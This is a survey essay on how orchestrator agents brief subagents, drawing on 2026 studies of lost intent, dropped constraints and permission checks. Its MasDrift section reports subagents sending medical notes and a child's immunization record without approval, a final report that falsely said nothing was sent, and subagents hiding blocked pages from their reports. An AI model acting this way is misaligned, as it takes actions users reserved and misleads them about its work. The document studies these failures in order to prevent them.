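Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, went further by expressing the commanders' priorities as numbers. Two Finnish Air Force commanders each wrote an intent for two air-defence operations and assigned weights to three criteria: keeping their own aircraft safe, destroying enemy aircraft and saving missiles. For one operation, a commander weighted these at 60%, 25% and 15%. One set of staff officers planned from the written intent alone, while another also had the weights and a computer model that used them to rank 2,041 possible plans.

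The commanders then watched simulations of the resulting operations without knowing how the staff had planned them, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each had followed their intent. The four operations planned from the written intent alone scored 2, 2, 3 and 2, while the four planned with the weights scored 4, 4, 5 and 5. The difference is large, but it comes from only two commanders, and the computer model may explain much of it. The simulated results could also have influenced the ratings, since the operations planned with the weights lost one friendly aircraft in total and the others lost eight.

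## What survives a handoff between models

In the battalion exercise, company commanders matched their superior's written intent in only 34% to 53% of their responses, depending on the counting method. Those commanders had the intent in writing, but a subagent may never receive the user's intent. The orchestrator can add wrong details to the brief and leave out limits that the user set. Several experiments in 2026 measured these errors.

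### Details the user never gave

Stojanovska and colleagues tested whether delegation helps with simple factual questions. Their four datasets covered the publication years of books, the ages at which people won Nobel Prizes, countries' economic growth and the launch years of products. Each request covered up to five facts. They compared a model with no tools, a single agent that could search the web, an orchestrator that had to delegate every question, and an orchestrator that could skip delegation when it could answer from memory. They ran each set-up on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model, using the same model as both orchestrator and subagent.

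Every dataset included older facts, which the models might have learned in training, and facts from after their training data ended. On the older facts, the single agent's average accuracy was 0.77. Orchestrators scored 0.77 when they had to delegate and 0.74 when they could choose whether to. On the newer facts, the single agent scored 0.75, while the orchestrators fell to 0.66 and 0.64 respectively. Models without tools scored 0.01, so these questions required a search.

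The averages combine very different results. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures fell from 0.89 when it worked alone to 0.35 when it had to delegate. In six of its eight tests, Qwen did better when it had to delegate than when it worked alone.

The wording of the briefs caused some of the losses. The orchestrators had instructions to make each question self-contained, and they often added the type of work or the author's name. When GPT-5 had to delegate, the type it added was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for new ones.

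For example, one request included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The subagent correctly answered 2015, which didn't help the user. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, the orchestrator asked about "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The subagent saw the novel in its search results three times but guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted that answer.

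The request that Stojanovska and colleagues quote for this dataset begins "Determine the release year for each of the following" and then lists titles without saying they are books, so the orchestrator wasn't contradicting the user in these cases. A single agent faces the same ambiguity and sometimes guesses wrong too, but it has the whole list and its search results. A subagent that receives one title and the word "film" can't tell that the other four titles are books.

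A more specific brief can therefore be worse. The brief about Lord Huron is more precise than the user's request, but a subagent that follows it exactly can't find the right answer. Banning additions wouldn't solve the problem, because some additions help. In another case, the orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book. An orchestrator could instead quote the user's words and mark its own additions as guesses, but Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this.

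### What subagents leave out of their reports

Subagents also left information out of their reports to the orchestrator. Websites often blocked the agents from opening a page. A single agent still got 73% of the affected facts right, compared with 54% when delegation was compulsory and 52% when it was optional. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source. In one delegated search, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, the site blocked it, and the subagent didn't mention this in its report. The orchestrator then sent more requests that were blocked in the same way.

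An obvious fix is to tell subagents to report pages they couldn't open. On requests for recent growth figures, this raised GPT-5's accuracy under compulsory delegation from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the 0.89 it achieved alone. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64. Each test had only 30 requests, so changes of this size could be largely due to chance. An instruction not to repeat equivalent searches made almost no difference.

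Orchestrators also sometimes rejected correct answers. One subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator, running on the same model, took the year to be 2022 and judged the answer wrong. Orchestrators challenged only about 0.3% of correct answers, though they asked for another answer to the same question in 6% to 9% of cases where they already had the right one.

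These tasks were poorly suited to showing the benefits of delegation, because looking up five facts uses little of a context window. They are better evidence about the drawbacks of a handoff than about whether large jobs need one.

### Copying and rewriting

Strong models can pass a message along accurately when that is all they have to do. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote briefs containing twelve facts, including people's roles, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. A model restated the brief, a fresh copy of the model restated that version, and so on for six steps. With a strong model, at least 97% of the facts survived in each of the five formats tested. Briefs in ordinary prose lost no facts when the instructions told the model to keep every fact and the exact names and numbers.

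A much weaker model (1.5 billion parameters) kept 61% to 82% of the facts. Zeng also replaced a name with a wrong one halfway along the weak model's chains. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of those chains, depending on the format. This is unsurprising, because nothing in the message showed that the name was wrong. A subagent looking for a song by Lord Huron is in the same position.

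An orchestrator has to decide which parts of the request each subagent needs and turn them into a new task, which is harder than copying the request. Zeng's result suggests that this rewriting is the main risk, at least for strong models, and that an orchestrator can avoid much of that risk by copying the passages that must not change.

### Permission to prepare but not to act

A user's limits are an obvious thing to copy when handing off a task. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to them in 600 harmless office tasks, in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task asked for some preparation and reserved certain actions for the user's approval. One task asked the agents to check a company's pending payments to suppliers and draft a batch for approval. The user had reserved sending the payments and posting them to the accounts, but the agents had working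 tools for both. Nobody tried to trick the agents, so any pressure to overstep came from the ordinary tendency to finish a job.

Xu and colleagues measured two kinds of failure. An unauthorized action occurs when a call to a reserved tool takes effect. Constraint loss occurs when a subagent receives a weaker version of the user's constraint, or none at all, and then acts, even if the action doesn't break the constraint. Software counted unauthorized actions from the logs. A language model judged constraint loss and agreed with human labels on 91% of a validation sample.

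They compared single agents with two kinds of team. In a peer network, agents hand work to one another and no one is in charge. In a hierarchy, an orchestrator delegates to subagents, either directly or through further layers of orchestrators. These are the averages over five models:

| Structure | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | 85% | 0.4% |
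| Peer networks | 86% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy, one level | 94% | 2.7% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 98% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 99% | 19.8% |

Hierarchies completed more of the work but took unauthorized actions far more often. The third level was especially hard to justify, because it raised completion by half a point and unauthorized action by eight points. Networks of eight peers overstepped no more than networks of two.

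Reserved actions increase with depth partly because deeper hierarchies make more tool calls. Three-level hierarchies made about twice as many calls as two-level ones, and by Xu and colleagues' counts, reserved actions made up about 1.1% of the calls in both. The share was about 0.5% with one level and 0.1% in networks of eight peers. Depth therefore seems to raise the risk per call up to the second level, after which it seems mainly to increase the number of calls.

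The instructions may also explain part of the gap between structures. Xu and colleagues told the single agent that it was responsible for "staying within what the user asked for". They told subagents in hierarchies to stay within their briefs, but also to complete them "end-to-end" and use all the relevant tools. If a brief omits the constraint, these instructions give the subagent reason to continue.

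### Lost constraints and ignored ones

The results for individual models complicate the idea that subagents overstep because the constraint never reached them. These figures are averages over the hierarchies:

| Models | Constraint loss | Unauthorized action |
| :- | :- | :- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10% | 17% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47% | 1% |
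| GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano | 51% | 25% |

With Qwen, agents overstepped in 17% of tasks but lost the constraint in only about 1%. In nearly all the tasks where agents overstepped, either the constraint arrived intact and a subagent broke it anyway, or the judging model missed the loss. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes the more worrying possibility, in which a constraint still appears in the prompt or summary "but no longer governs the action that matters". Copying constraints more accurately would do little to prevent this.

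GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite pattern. As orchestrator it dropped or weakened the constraint in almost half the tasks, but its subagents, also Sol, hardly ever took a reserved action. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the lead and replaced all its subagents with the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, unauthorized actions rose to 25%, well above the rate for either model on its own. Developers have a strong financial reason to use this arrangement, and tests of Sol alone would have made it look safe, because Sol's restraint as a subagent hid the flaws in its briefs.

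In one of these mixed runs, a doctor asked for a draft consultation note to sign before it went back to the referring physician. Sol's brief, about 1,700 characters long, included an instruction to mark the note for the clinician's signature or review, but no instruction not to send it. The next orchestrator down forwarded an empty message. A Nano subagent then restated the goal as drafting and routing the note, sent the note to the referring physician, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside system.

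In another run, Sol wrote the constraint correctly, but a Nano orchestrator in the middle sent its two subagents an empty message. Both subagents sent a child's immunization record to a school before the nurse had reviewed it. The user was told in the final report that nothing had been sent. Xu and colleagues see the same structure in a July 2026 incident in which a coding subagent deleted most of a user's home directory.

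Xu and colleagues' standing instructions required nine headings in every brief, including one for the user's authorization boundary and another for the current state of authorization, so a missing field can't explain the omission. The orchestrator still had to write the correct information under those headings.

Lost constraints didn't always lead to harm. In peer networks, the same mixture of Sol and Nano lost the constraint in 43% of tasks but overstepped in only 0.2%. This may be partly because the opening agent sees the user's request and can do much of the work itself.

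### The first handoff

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models delegation as a gradual loss of the user's intent. If each handoff loses a share ε of that intent, the share lost after *k* handoffs is 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. At 3% per handoff, five handoffs lose 14% and ten lose 26%.

Xu and colleagues found that the first handoff is riskier than later ones, whereas the formula assumes that all handoffs are equally risky. Of the 3,950 losses they located, 88% happened at the first handoff. In three-level hierarchies the figure was 72%, but equal risk across the three handoffs would have put it between a third and a half. An orchestrator turns a request into a task when it writes the first brief, so these results fit the idea that rewriting loses more than copying.

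The 88% figure mostly describes one model, because three quarters of the losses came from the two set-ups that Sol led. With DeepSeek, 53% of losses happened at the first handoff and 45% at the second. Somebody with time to check only one brief should check the first, but details can still be lost after a correct first brief, as happened with the immunization record.

### How a requirement becomes a caveat

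A constraint can stay in a brief but no longer read as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using invented office tasks. One model correctly identified an obstacle, such as a missing security approval for sharing a file. Another wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the original policy. In one illustration, the handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't delay the work past its deadline, and the third model asks to send the file.

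When the handoff stated the obstacle directly, the third model never took a forbidden action. When it left the approval for someone later in the chain to resolve, 77% of the handoffs weakened the constraint and 61% led to a forbidden action. These rates show that weak wording can lead to forbidden actions, but they don't measure how often weak wording occurs in practice. Sun and colleagues deliberately induced the weakening and instructed the acting model to treat explicit obstacles as binding and caveats as optional.

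Their attempt to repair the handoffs is more useful to someone writing briefs. They took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, which led to forbidden actions 85% of the time. They then added four items: a statement that the work must stop, the missing condition, the person who could satisfy it, and a safe alternative. Forbidden actions fell to zero. The rate was 7% when they left out the statement that the work must stop, but stayed at zero when they left out any one of the other items. Telling the acting model to check its authorization also cut the rate, to 1.6%, but the handoff would still be damaged for any later agent that relied on it.

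Models can stop following prohibitions even without a handoff. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave single agents formatting rules at the start of long conversations. As the conversations went on, models tended to break prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points, but kept following requirements, such as including an incident number. One model's compliance with the ban fell from 73% to 33%, while it included the incident number every time. Formatting rules are much less serious than a ban on sending medical records, and one model's compliance hardly fell, so the result may not generalize. If it does, an orchestrator might do better to pair each prohibition with something the subagent must produce, such as a draft and a request for approval.

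### Two ways to check permission

Because briefs are unreliable, Xu and colleagues also tried checking the agents' actions with software. Their two remedies share these steps:

1. Before work starts, a separate model reads the user's request and the name and description of every tool.
2. It writes a rule for each tool. The rule defines what the agents may use the tool for, and whether they may use it now, only after approval, or never.
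3. Whenever an agent tries to use a tool, the system compares the attempt with the rule. It allows the call if the use clearly fits and needs no approval. It asks the user if the fit is unclear or the rule requires approval, and refuses otherwise.

In the supplier job, the agents could draft the payment batch immediately but send payments only after approval. The rules barred tools unrelated to the job, such as a search of the policy manual.

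The remedy Source keeps these rules outside the team and checks every call against them, regardless of what the briefs contain. The other remedy, Chain, passes the rules along with the task. At each handoff, a model receives the current rules, the subtask and the subagent's role, but not the user's original request, and proposes tighter rules. Software keeps all the old limits, adds the new ones and discards any change that would loosen them. It then checks the subagent's calls against the updated rules.

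Chain reduced unauthorized actions to at most 0.2% of tasks, but it also blocked up to 55% of the calls that the tasks required, and completion fell by up to 36 points. Source blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and reduced completion by 1.6 points overall. With Sol leading Nano, Source cut unauthorized actions from 12.5% to 2.0% across all team structures.

Source's remaining violations, which reached 5% with some models, mostly came from how the test handled approval. There was no real user, so the system approved every request for confirmation. When Xu and colleagues rescored the same runs with every request refused, unauthorized actions fell to 0.1% or less. The refusals lowered completion by about a point or less with most models, and by nearly six points with Sol.

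Chain did worse because it required a model to predict which tools a subagent would need. If the guess was too strict, no model further down could loosen the rule, and each extra level added another chance for this mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that authority should never widen from one handoff to the next. Chain's results suggest that following this principle is safe but worsens results when a model does the narrowing at every step. Source depends on a single reading of the request, which could also be wrong but was right about 98% to 99% of the time in these tasks, where users stated their limits clearly.

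### When the user changes the goal

The cases so far assume that the user's request stays fixed. If the user changes it, passing on an accurate copy of the old request is a mistake. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intent drift" for cases in which withdrawn or replaced instructions still influence what an agent does. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, takes tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics problems, and spreads them over a conversation in which a simulated user adds, changes and withdraws requirements. By the end, the user's requirements are exactly those of the original task.

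Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 125 tasks. The models completely solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when the user stated the final task directly, and 18% to 26% in the hardest conversations.

Length alone doesn't explain the drop. One model averaged 0.78 on direct requests, 0.47 on changing conversations, and 0.73 on equally long conversations in which the user gave the whole task at the start and then changed nothing. This last condition removes both the outdated instructions and the need to piece the task together from many messages, so either could contribute to the gap between 0.47 and 0.73.

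Summarizing the conversation didn't reliably help. On another set of conversations, the model scored 0.37 with the full history, and 0.35 and 0.39 with two systems that condense it. A summary can include both the old instruction and the new one without making clear which applies. Zhang and colleagues' tool, StateForge, keeps a running list of the requirements still in force and removes conclusions based on withdrawn ones. It raised the score to 0.47. But in a separate comparison, a plain recap that used as much computation did about as well, so the list may not be the reason for the improvement.

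IntentFlux tests a single agent in conversation, with no handoffs, but one of its results is relevant to briefing subagents. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model a perfect list of the final requirements but left the old conversation in place, it scored 0.55. It scored 0.78 when given only the final request. A fork that inherits the whole conversation resembles the first case, and a fresh subagent with an up-to-date brief resembles the second. This is some evidence for starting subagents fresh, provided the orchestrator can work out what the user now wants, which was difficult for these models.

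A brief can also become outdated while the subagent is working. If the shop owner first allows three days of payment retries and then cuts the limit to one, the brief contains the old figure until the orchestrator corrects it.

### What this means for the two styles

Neither Stojanovska and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compared intent-based briefs with detailed ones, so their experiments can't establish which style loses less information. The experiments do indicate what writers of each kind of brief need to get right.

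Goals usually survived the handoff. Hierarchies completed nearly all the required work in MasDrift, and the worst changes of goal, such as the book that became a song, happened when the orchestrator didn't recognize the subject. Constraints failed more often, either because the orchestrator left them out or because subagents broke them. This is a serious problem for intent-based briefs, which rely on constraints to rule out bad methods. If the brief omits the sentence that forbids sending the note, a subagent with wide latitude can reasonably treat sending it as part of the job.

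A detailed brief gives some protection when a constraint is lost. If its last step is "save the draft and stop", a subagent that follows the steps won't send anything. But the orchestrator has to write that step, and Sol's long brief for the consultation note shows that an orchestrator can include plenty of detail and still omit the point that matters.

With either style, the orchestrator should copy the user's constraints word for word and state plainly that the subagent must stop when it reaches one. For irreversible actions, a check against the original request is safer than any wording. This check works best when a constraint concerns a particular tool, as most constraints in MasDrift did. It could easily miss a double charge, because each charge could look legitimate on its own.

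## Whether purposes or steps produce better work

In 2025, people who built teams of agents mostly recommended writing longer, more explicit briefs. By mid-2026, the companies that make the leading models were telling developers to delete instructions. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because most of the detail that helped in 2025 did not prescribe steps.

### The case for detail in 2025

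Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans an investigation and sends out subagents to search in parallel. At first the lead agent could write briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Subagents misread their tasks or ran identical searches. In one case, a subagent looked into the 2021 car-industry chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

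Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The objective and output format describe the result, and the boundaries define the subagent's part of the job. Only the guidance on tools and sources concerns method, and it narrows the subagent's choices without setting an order of work.

The lead agent's instructions contained some firm numbers. Early versions had started 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic added rules about effort: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than 10 subagents for complex research. For the search itself, Anthropic preferred "good heuristics rather than rigid rules", because researchers change direction as they find things. For example, agents tended to open with long queries that returned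 few results, so Anthropic told them to start with short, broad ones and then narrow down.

Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90% on Anthropic's internal research test. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of better briefs, because multi-agent systems also processed more text. They used about 15 times as much as a chat, compared with 4 times for single agents, and Anthropic found that the amount of text processed accounted for 80% of the variation in scores on a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic gave no separate figure for the change from short briefs to full ones, so its case for detailed briefs rests on the failures it observed.

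### What went wrong in 1,642 runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (full records of agent teams at work) from seven systems. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general research, and most of the models were from the GPT-4 generation. Experts read about 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure, which make up a classification called MAST. A language model matched the experts' labels with 94% accuracy in a trial, then labelled the whole collection.

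Failures of system design made up 44% of the total, failures of coordination 32%, and inadequate checking the rest. The largest components of the 44% were agents repeating steps they had already done (16%), failing to notice that the task was finished (12%) and disobeying the task's requirements (12%), so the figure should not be read as the share caused by bad briefs. Clearer stopping conditions might prevent some failures of the first two kinds. Disobedience is harder to fix by rewording the task. When Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, for a version of the word game Wordle, it wrote a program with a fixed list of words. When they explicitly ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev used one again and introduced new errors.

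They also rewrote ChatDev's role descriptions. The agent playing the chief product officer had sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive too early, so the new descriptions let only the senior agent end a discussion. The new descriptions also instructed the reviewing agents to look for edge cases specific to the task. Success on a set of 32 small programs rose from 8 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%), and success on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, rose from 89.6% to 90.3%. Changing the workflow so that the team kept revising until the chief technology officer approved produced larger gains, to 13 of the small programs (40.6%) and 91.5% on HumanEval. With only 32 small programs, gains of three or even five could easily be due to chance.

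A test on 200 mathematics problems, repeated six times, provides stronger evidence. Cemri and colleagues gave the prompt a clearer structure and added a section on verification, which raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.8% to 89.8% and GPT-4o's from 84.3% to 89.0%. Telling a model to check its answer prescribes a step, but the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from that step and how much from the clearer structure.

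The study's best support for steps is its comparison of ChatDev with MetaGPT, another simulated software company, whose designers wrote standard operating procedures into each agent's role. With the same model and programming problems, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures but 1.56 times as many checking failures, perhaps because ChatDev has separate phases for testing and review. Cemri and colleagues think the procedures explain MetaGPT's advantage, and they may be right, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

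### The reversal in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing "the destination rather than every step". Its customer service example gives the model the goal of resolving the customer's issue and then defines success. The model must decide eligibility from the policy and account data, complete any allowed action before replying, and ask for the smallest missing piece of information if it lacks evidence. The guide advises against prescribing a sequence of steps, such as inspecting A, then inspecting B, then comparing every field, unless every step is required.

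OpenAI says the older style specified more of the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. It warns that with GPT-5.5, the extra instructions about process can add noise, narrow the range of solutions the model considers and make its answers mechanical. It reserves words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for requirements that never change, such as safety rules and required output fields. For judgement calls, such as whether to search again, it prefers to give the model a rule for deciding.

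According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, leaner standing prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of internal coding-agent tests, while reducing the amount of text processed by 41% to 66% and the cost by 33% to 67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and gives neither the number of runs nor the prompts. Its accompanying advice is to remove repeated instructions and examples and to simplify tool descriptions, so the gain can't be credited to removing steps. On steps, OpenAI tells developers only that they "often do not need to prescribe every step", and asks them to keep supplying background, hard constraints, limits on what the model may do without approval, and criteria for success.

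The advice for GPT-6 only partly follows the trend, and a developer who moves to it may delete some instructions and add others. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models did, but it is also more sensitive to anything else in its context. One unclear or conflicting line in a skill file, which is a reusable set of instructions, may cause it to pause and stop work early. It is also more likely than earlier models to ask a question instead of making an assumption. It may delegate less than a developer wants, so OpenAI recommends specifying when and how much to use subagents. OpenAI supplies several paragraphs of ready-made wording for these problems.

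Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. The new one tells it to match the comments, naming and idiom of the surrounding code. Anthropic knew that the old rule was wrong for some complicated code, but accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments without it.

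The finding of "no measurable loss" is evidence that the removed text was unnecessary, but not that it did harm. Anthropic also moved some of the text instead of deleting it. Instructions for code review and verification went into separate files that Claude loads when it needs them, and instructions for using tools went into the tools' descriptions. The share of the guidance that Claude can do without is therefore probably much less than 80%.

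Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work, though it includes no measurements. It also recommends giving the reason for a request, since the model tends to do better when it understands the intent. The suggested template states the larger task, who it is for and what the result will let them do before making the request. Anthropic still recommends explicit limits, because Fable 5 occasionally takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email. Most of this advice presumably applies to later versions, since Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says Fable 5 prompts should perform well without changes.

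In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic suggests explaining the rule "NEVER use ellipses" by telling the model that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't know how to pronounce ellipses. A model given that reason can also avoid other symbols the engine can't pronounce, which the rule alone doesn't cover.

### Fewer words, fewer steps, more purpose

This advice combines three changes that a developer could make separately. The stepwise brief in the payment job could be a third shorter and still prescribe all six steps. Replacing the steps with a purpose and constraints made that brief slightly longer. An orchestrator could also keep every step and add one sentence explaining why the shop wants retries.

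The evidence for the three changes is very uneven:

| Change | Evidence from the models' makers |
| :- | :- |
| Fewer words | OpenAI: scores up by roughly 10% to 15%. Anthropic: no measurable loss after cutting over 80% |
| Fewer prescribed steps | Both companies recommend it, and Anthropic warns that old skills can lower quality. Neither gives a separate figure |
| More stated purpose | Anthropic reports that Fable 5 tends to do better. No figure |

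The only numbers concern the change that is least relevant to the choice between intent-based and detailed briefs. They are all consistent with writing steps, provided the steps are short and stated only once.

Sorting the advice this way also makes the reversal look smaller. Anthropic's subagents lacked an objective, an output format and boundaries in 2025, and OpenAI's outcome-first prompts of 2026 contain all three. The real disagreements are over repetition, examples and absolute rules. Anthropic was already recommending rules of thumb over rigid procedures in 2025.

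The companies also still use steps. Anthropic's guide recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. For applications that might answer questions about children's medicines, it supplies a passage to copy exactly, with different wording for different models. In one version, Claude asks for the child's age and weight if it has neither, looks up the product's label, checks it against an official copy, and gives no dose from memory if it can't find one. This is close to a detailed specification, used where a small error could seriously harm an infant. For open-ended reasoning, the same guide prefers general instructions, because Claude's reasoning is often better than a plan a person would write for it.

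### Standing prompts and briefs

Nearly all the figures from 2026 concern standing prompts, which a developer writes once for many different requests. A step in a standing prompt will be wrong for some of those requests, even if it is sensible on average. An orchestrator writes a brief for one task and can fit the steps to it. Anthropic similarly notes that text used across many requests can't be as specific as a prompt for one. Prescribed steps should therefore do less damage in a brief than in a standing prompt, at least when the orchestrator knows the material.

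Leaving things out of a subagent's brief is riskier, though. Anthropic could delete rules because Claude could rely on the surrounding context. A fresh subagent can match the comments in code it reads, but it doesn't have the user's conversation. An orchestrator that copied the new brevity without adding purpose and background could again write briefs like "research the semiconductor shortage".

The companies also have an interest in presenting each new model as needing less guidance than the last. But they charge by the amount of text processed, so advice to send less of it reduces their revenue. Although they have probably run more tests of prompts than anyone else, outsiders can't check the results. A developer would be wise to follow OpenAI's suggestion to remove one group of instructions at a time and rerun the same tests.

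### Why a step can stop helping

The makers' explanation for the reversal is that better models need less direction. A little arithmetic makes this more precise. Consider one decision in a task, and suppose that:

- *p* is the chance that the subagent gets the decision wrong when left alone;
- *q* is the chance that the orchestrator's prescribed step is wrong;
- *f* is the chance that the subagent follows the step.

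A subagent that is wrong with probability *p* when it chooses its own method succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose the orchestrator specifies a step that is wrong with probability *q*, and the subagent follows it with probability *f*. If a subagent that ignores the step does as well as one that never received it, the probability of success becomes *f*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*). The difference is *f*(*p* − *q*), so the step helps only when the orchestrator is less likely to be wrong than the subagent.

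Suppose the orchestrator's steps are wrong 5% of the time and the subagent always follows them. If the subagent would err 10% of the time on its own, the steps raise its accuracy by five percentage points. If a better subagent would err only 2% of the time, the same steps lower its accuracy by three points. Improving the orchestrator lowers *q*, the rate at which its steps are wrong, but by less for material that nobody has inspected yet. Better instruction-following raises *f*, the rate at which the subagent follows the steps, which makes good steps more useful and bad ones more harmful.

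If knowing the purpose lets the better subagent reject half the wrong steps while still following the right ones, its loss shrinks from three points to about half a point. The weaker subagent's gain grows from five points to about seven. On these assumptions, purpose and steps together work better than steps alone. The numbers are invented, and whether models reject bad steps more often when they know the purpose is an empirical question.

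### Evidence on capability

Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) found in *The Harness Effect* that weaker models gained less from a structured system than stronger models did. The reverse might be expected if weaker models need more direction. The researchers work for Writer, which sells software for running AI agents in companies. A harness is the program around a model that assembles its context, offers it tools and delegates work. They ran 22 office tasks on six models, first with Writer's previous harness and then with its new one, keeping the tasks, models and judges the same.

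The new harness cut the average cost per task by 41%, and cost fell for every model. Average quality hardly changed, moving from 0.78 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models differed. The new harness could also delegate to subagents, which the old one could not, so the delegation scores have no earlier figure for comparison:

| Model | Change in quality | Score on delegation tasks |
| :- | :- | :- |
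| Palmyra X6 (Writer's own) | +0.079 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.073 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | +0.050 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.1 | +0.028 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | +0.010 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 | −0.031 | 0.42 |

The models that had scored best with the old harness gained most from the new one, with a correlation of 0.99. Sayed Ali and colleagues call this suggestive, since it rests on six models. Each of the nine areas of ability has only two or three tasks on average, and Writer's own model came first, which is a reason for some caution. Quality fell in 7 of 48 combinations of model and ability, all on the three weaker models. Six of the seven involved external tools, slide presentations or predefined multi-step workflows called "Playbooks".

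This counts against the claim that following a procedure can always make up for a model's weakness. It doesn't show that steps in a brief hurt weak models, because Writer replaced the whole harness at once, including how it stores history, calls tools and handles errors. A weak model could benefit from a short list of steps and still struggle with a system that offers it more tools and the option to delegate.

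In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested delegation on 166 tasks in areas such as course management, online retail and academic research. They judged that a single agent was efficient enough for 77 tasks and that the other 89 called for subagents. For each of the 89, they wrote a near-ideal plan specifying when to start a group of subagents, which kinds to use and which subtasks to give them. The plan for a survey of research papers, for example, used nine subagents in three groups.

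One version of their system, called Oracle, puts this plan into the orchestrator's prompt. The plan only settles who does what. The orchestrator still has to write each brief, and could write it in either style, so Oracle doesn't test detailed specification. Ding and colleagues' main index also can't separate a good plan from a good result. It multiplies a score for how closely the delegation matches the ideal plan by a score comparing the team with a single agent on success, speed and cost, where 50% means equal. An orchestrator that receives the ideal plan has an obvious advantage on the first score.

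Without the plan, the best version scored 20.8%. A team that matched the plan perfectly and did as well as a single agent would score only 50%. If the team did as well as a single agent, a score of 20.8% would mean a match of about 42% with the plan.

Ding and colleagues compared a team with a single agent across eight models. Delegation made most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) more successful and faster, but more expensive. It made the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, less successful, slower and more expensive. The closed models are probably also the more capable ones, which would make this the reverse of Writer's pattern. Both results can be true because Writer compared two harnesses, not a team with a single agent, and a strong model may write good briefs but still gain little from delegating.

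### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the purpose and the steps of a brief separately, with language models as both orchestrator and subagent. In the nearest test with people, by Winner and colleagues, after the mission changed, statements of values guided subordinates better than preferred actions did.

Ding and colleagues offer an indirect test involving a single compulsory step. In one version of their system, the orchestrator decided for itself when to delegate, and it delegated too cautiously. Another version had the same kinds of subagents but required the orchestrator to call a planning agent first, and it delegated too much. The best version had no compulsory planning step but gave the orchestrator a choice of specialized subagents, such as a financial analyst or a report builder. The comparison illustrates how a compulsory step can replace one error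 with its opposite, but it is limited evidence about steps in a subagent's brief, because the step applied to the orchestrator and all three versions ran on one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

There is also no controlled test of what happens when a prescribed step becomes wrong partway through a task, which is the situation the friction argument concerns. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), an engineer reports that Claude follows overly specific instructions even when changing course would be better, and that when instructions are too vague it falls back on standard industry practice that may not suit the task. He recommends giving Claude a plan and telling it that if an unexpected case forces a deviation, it should choose the conservative option, record it under "Deviations" and keep going. This is one experienced user's impression of one model, but it agrees with the museum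 search by Ruan and colleagues' system, where the orchestrator's wrong catalogue numbers became part of the brief.

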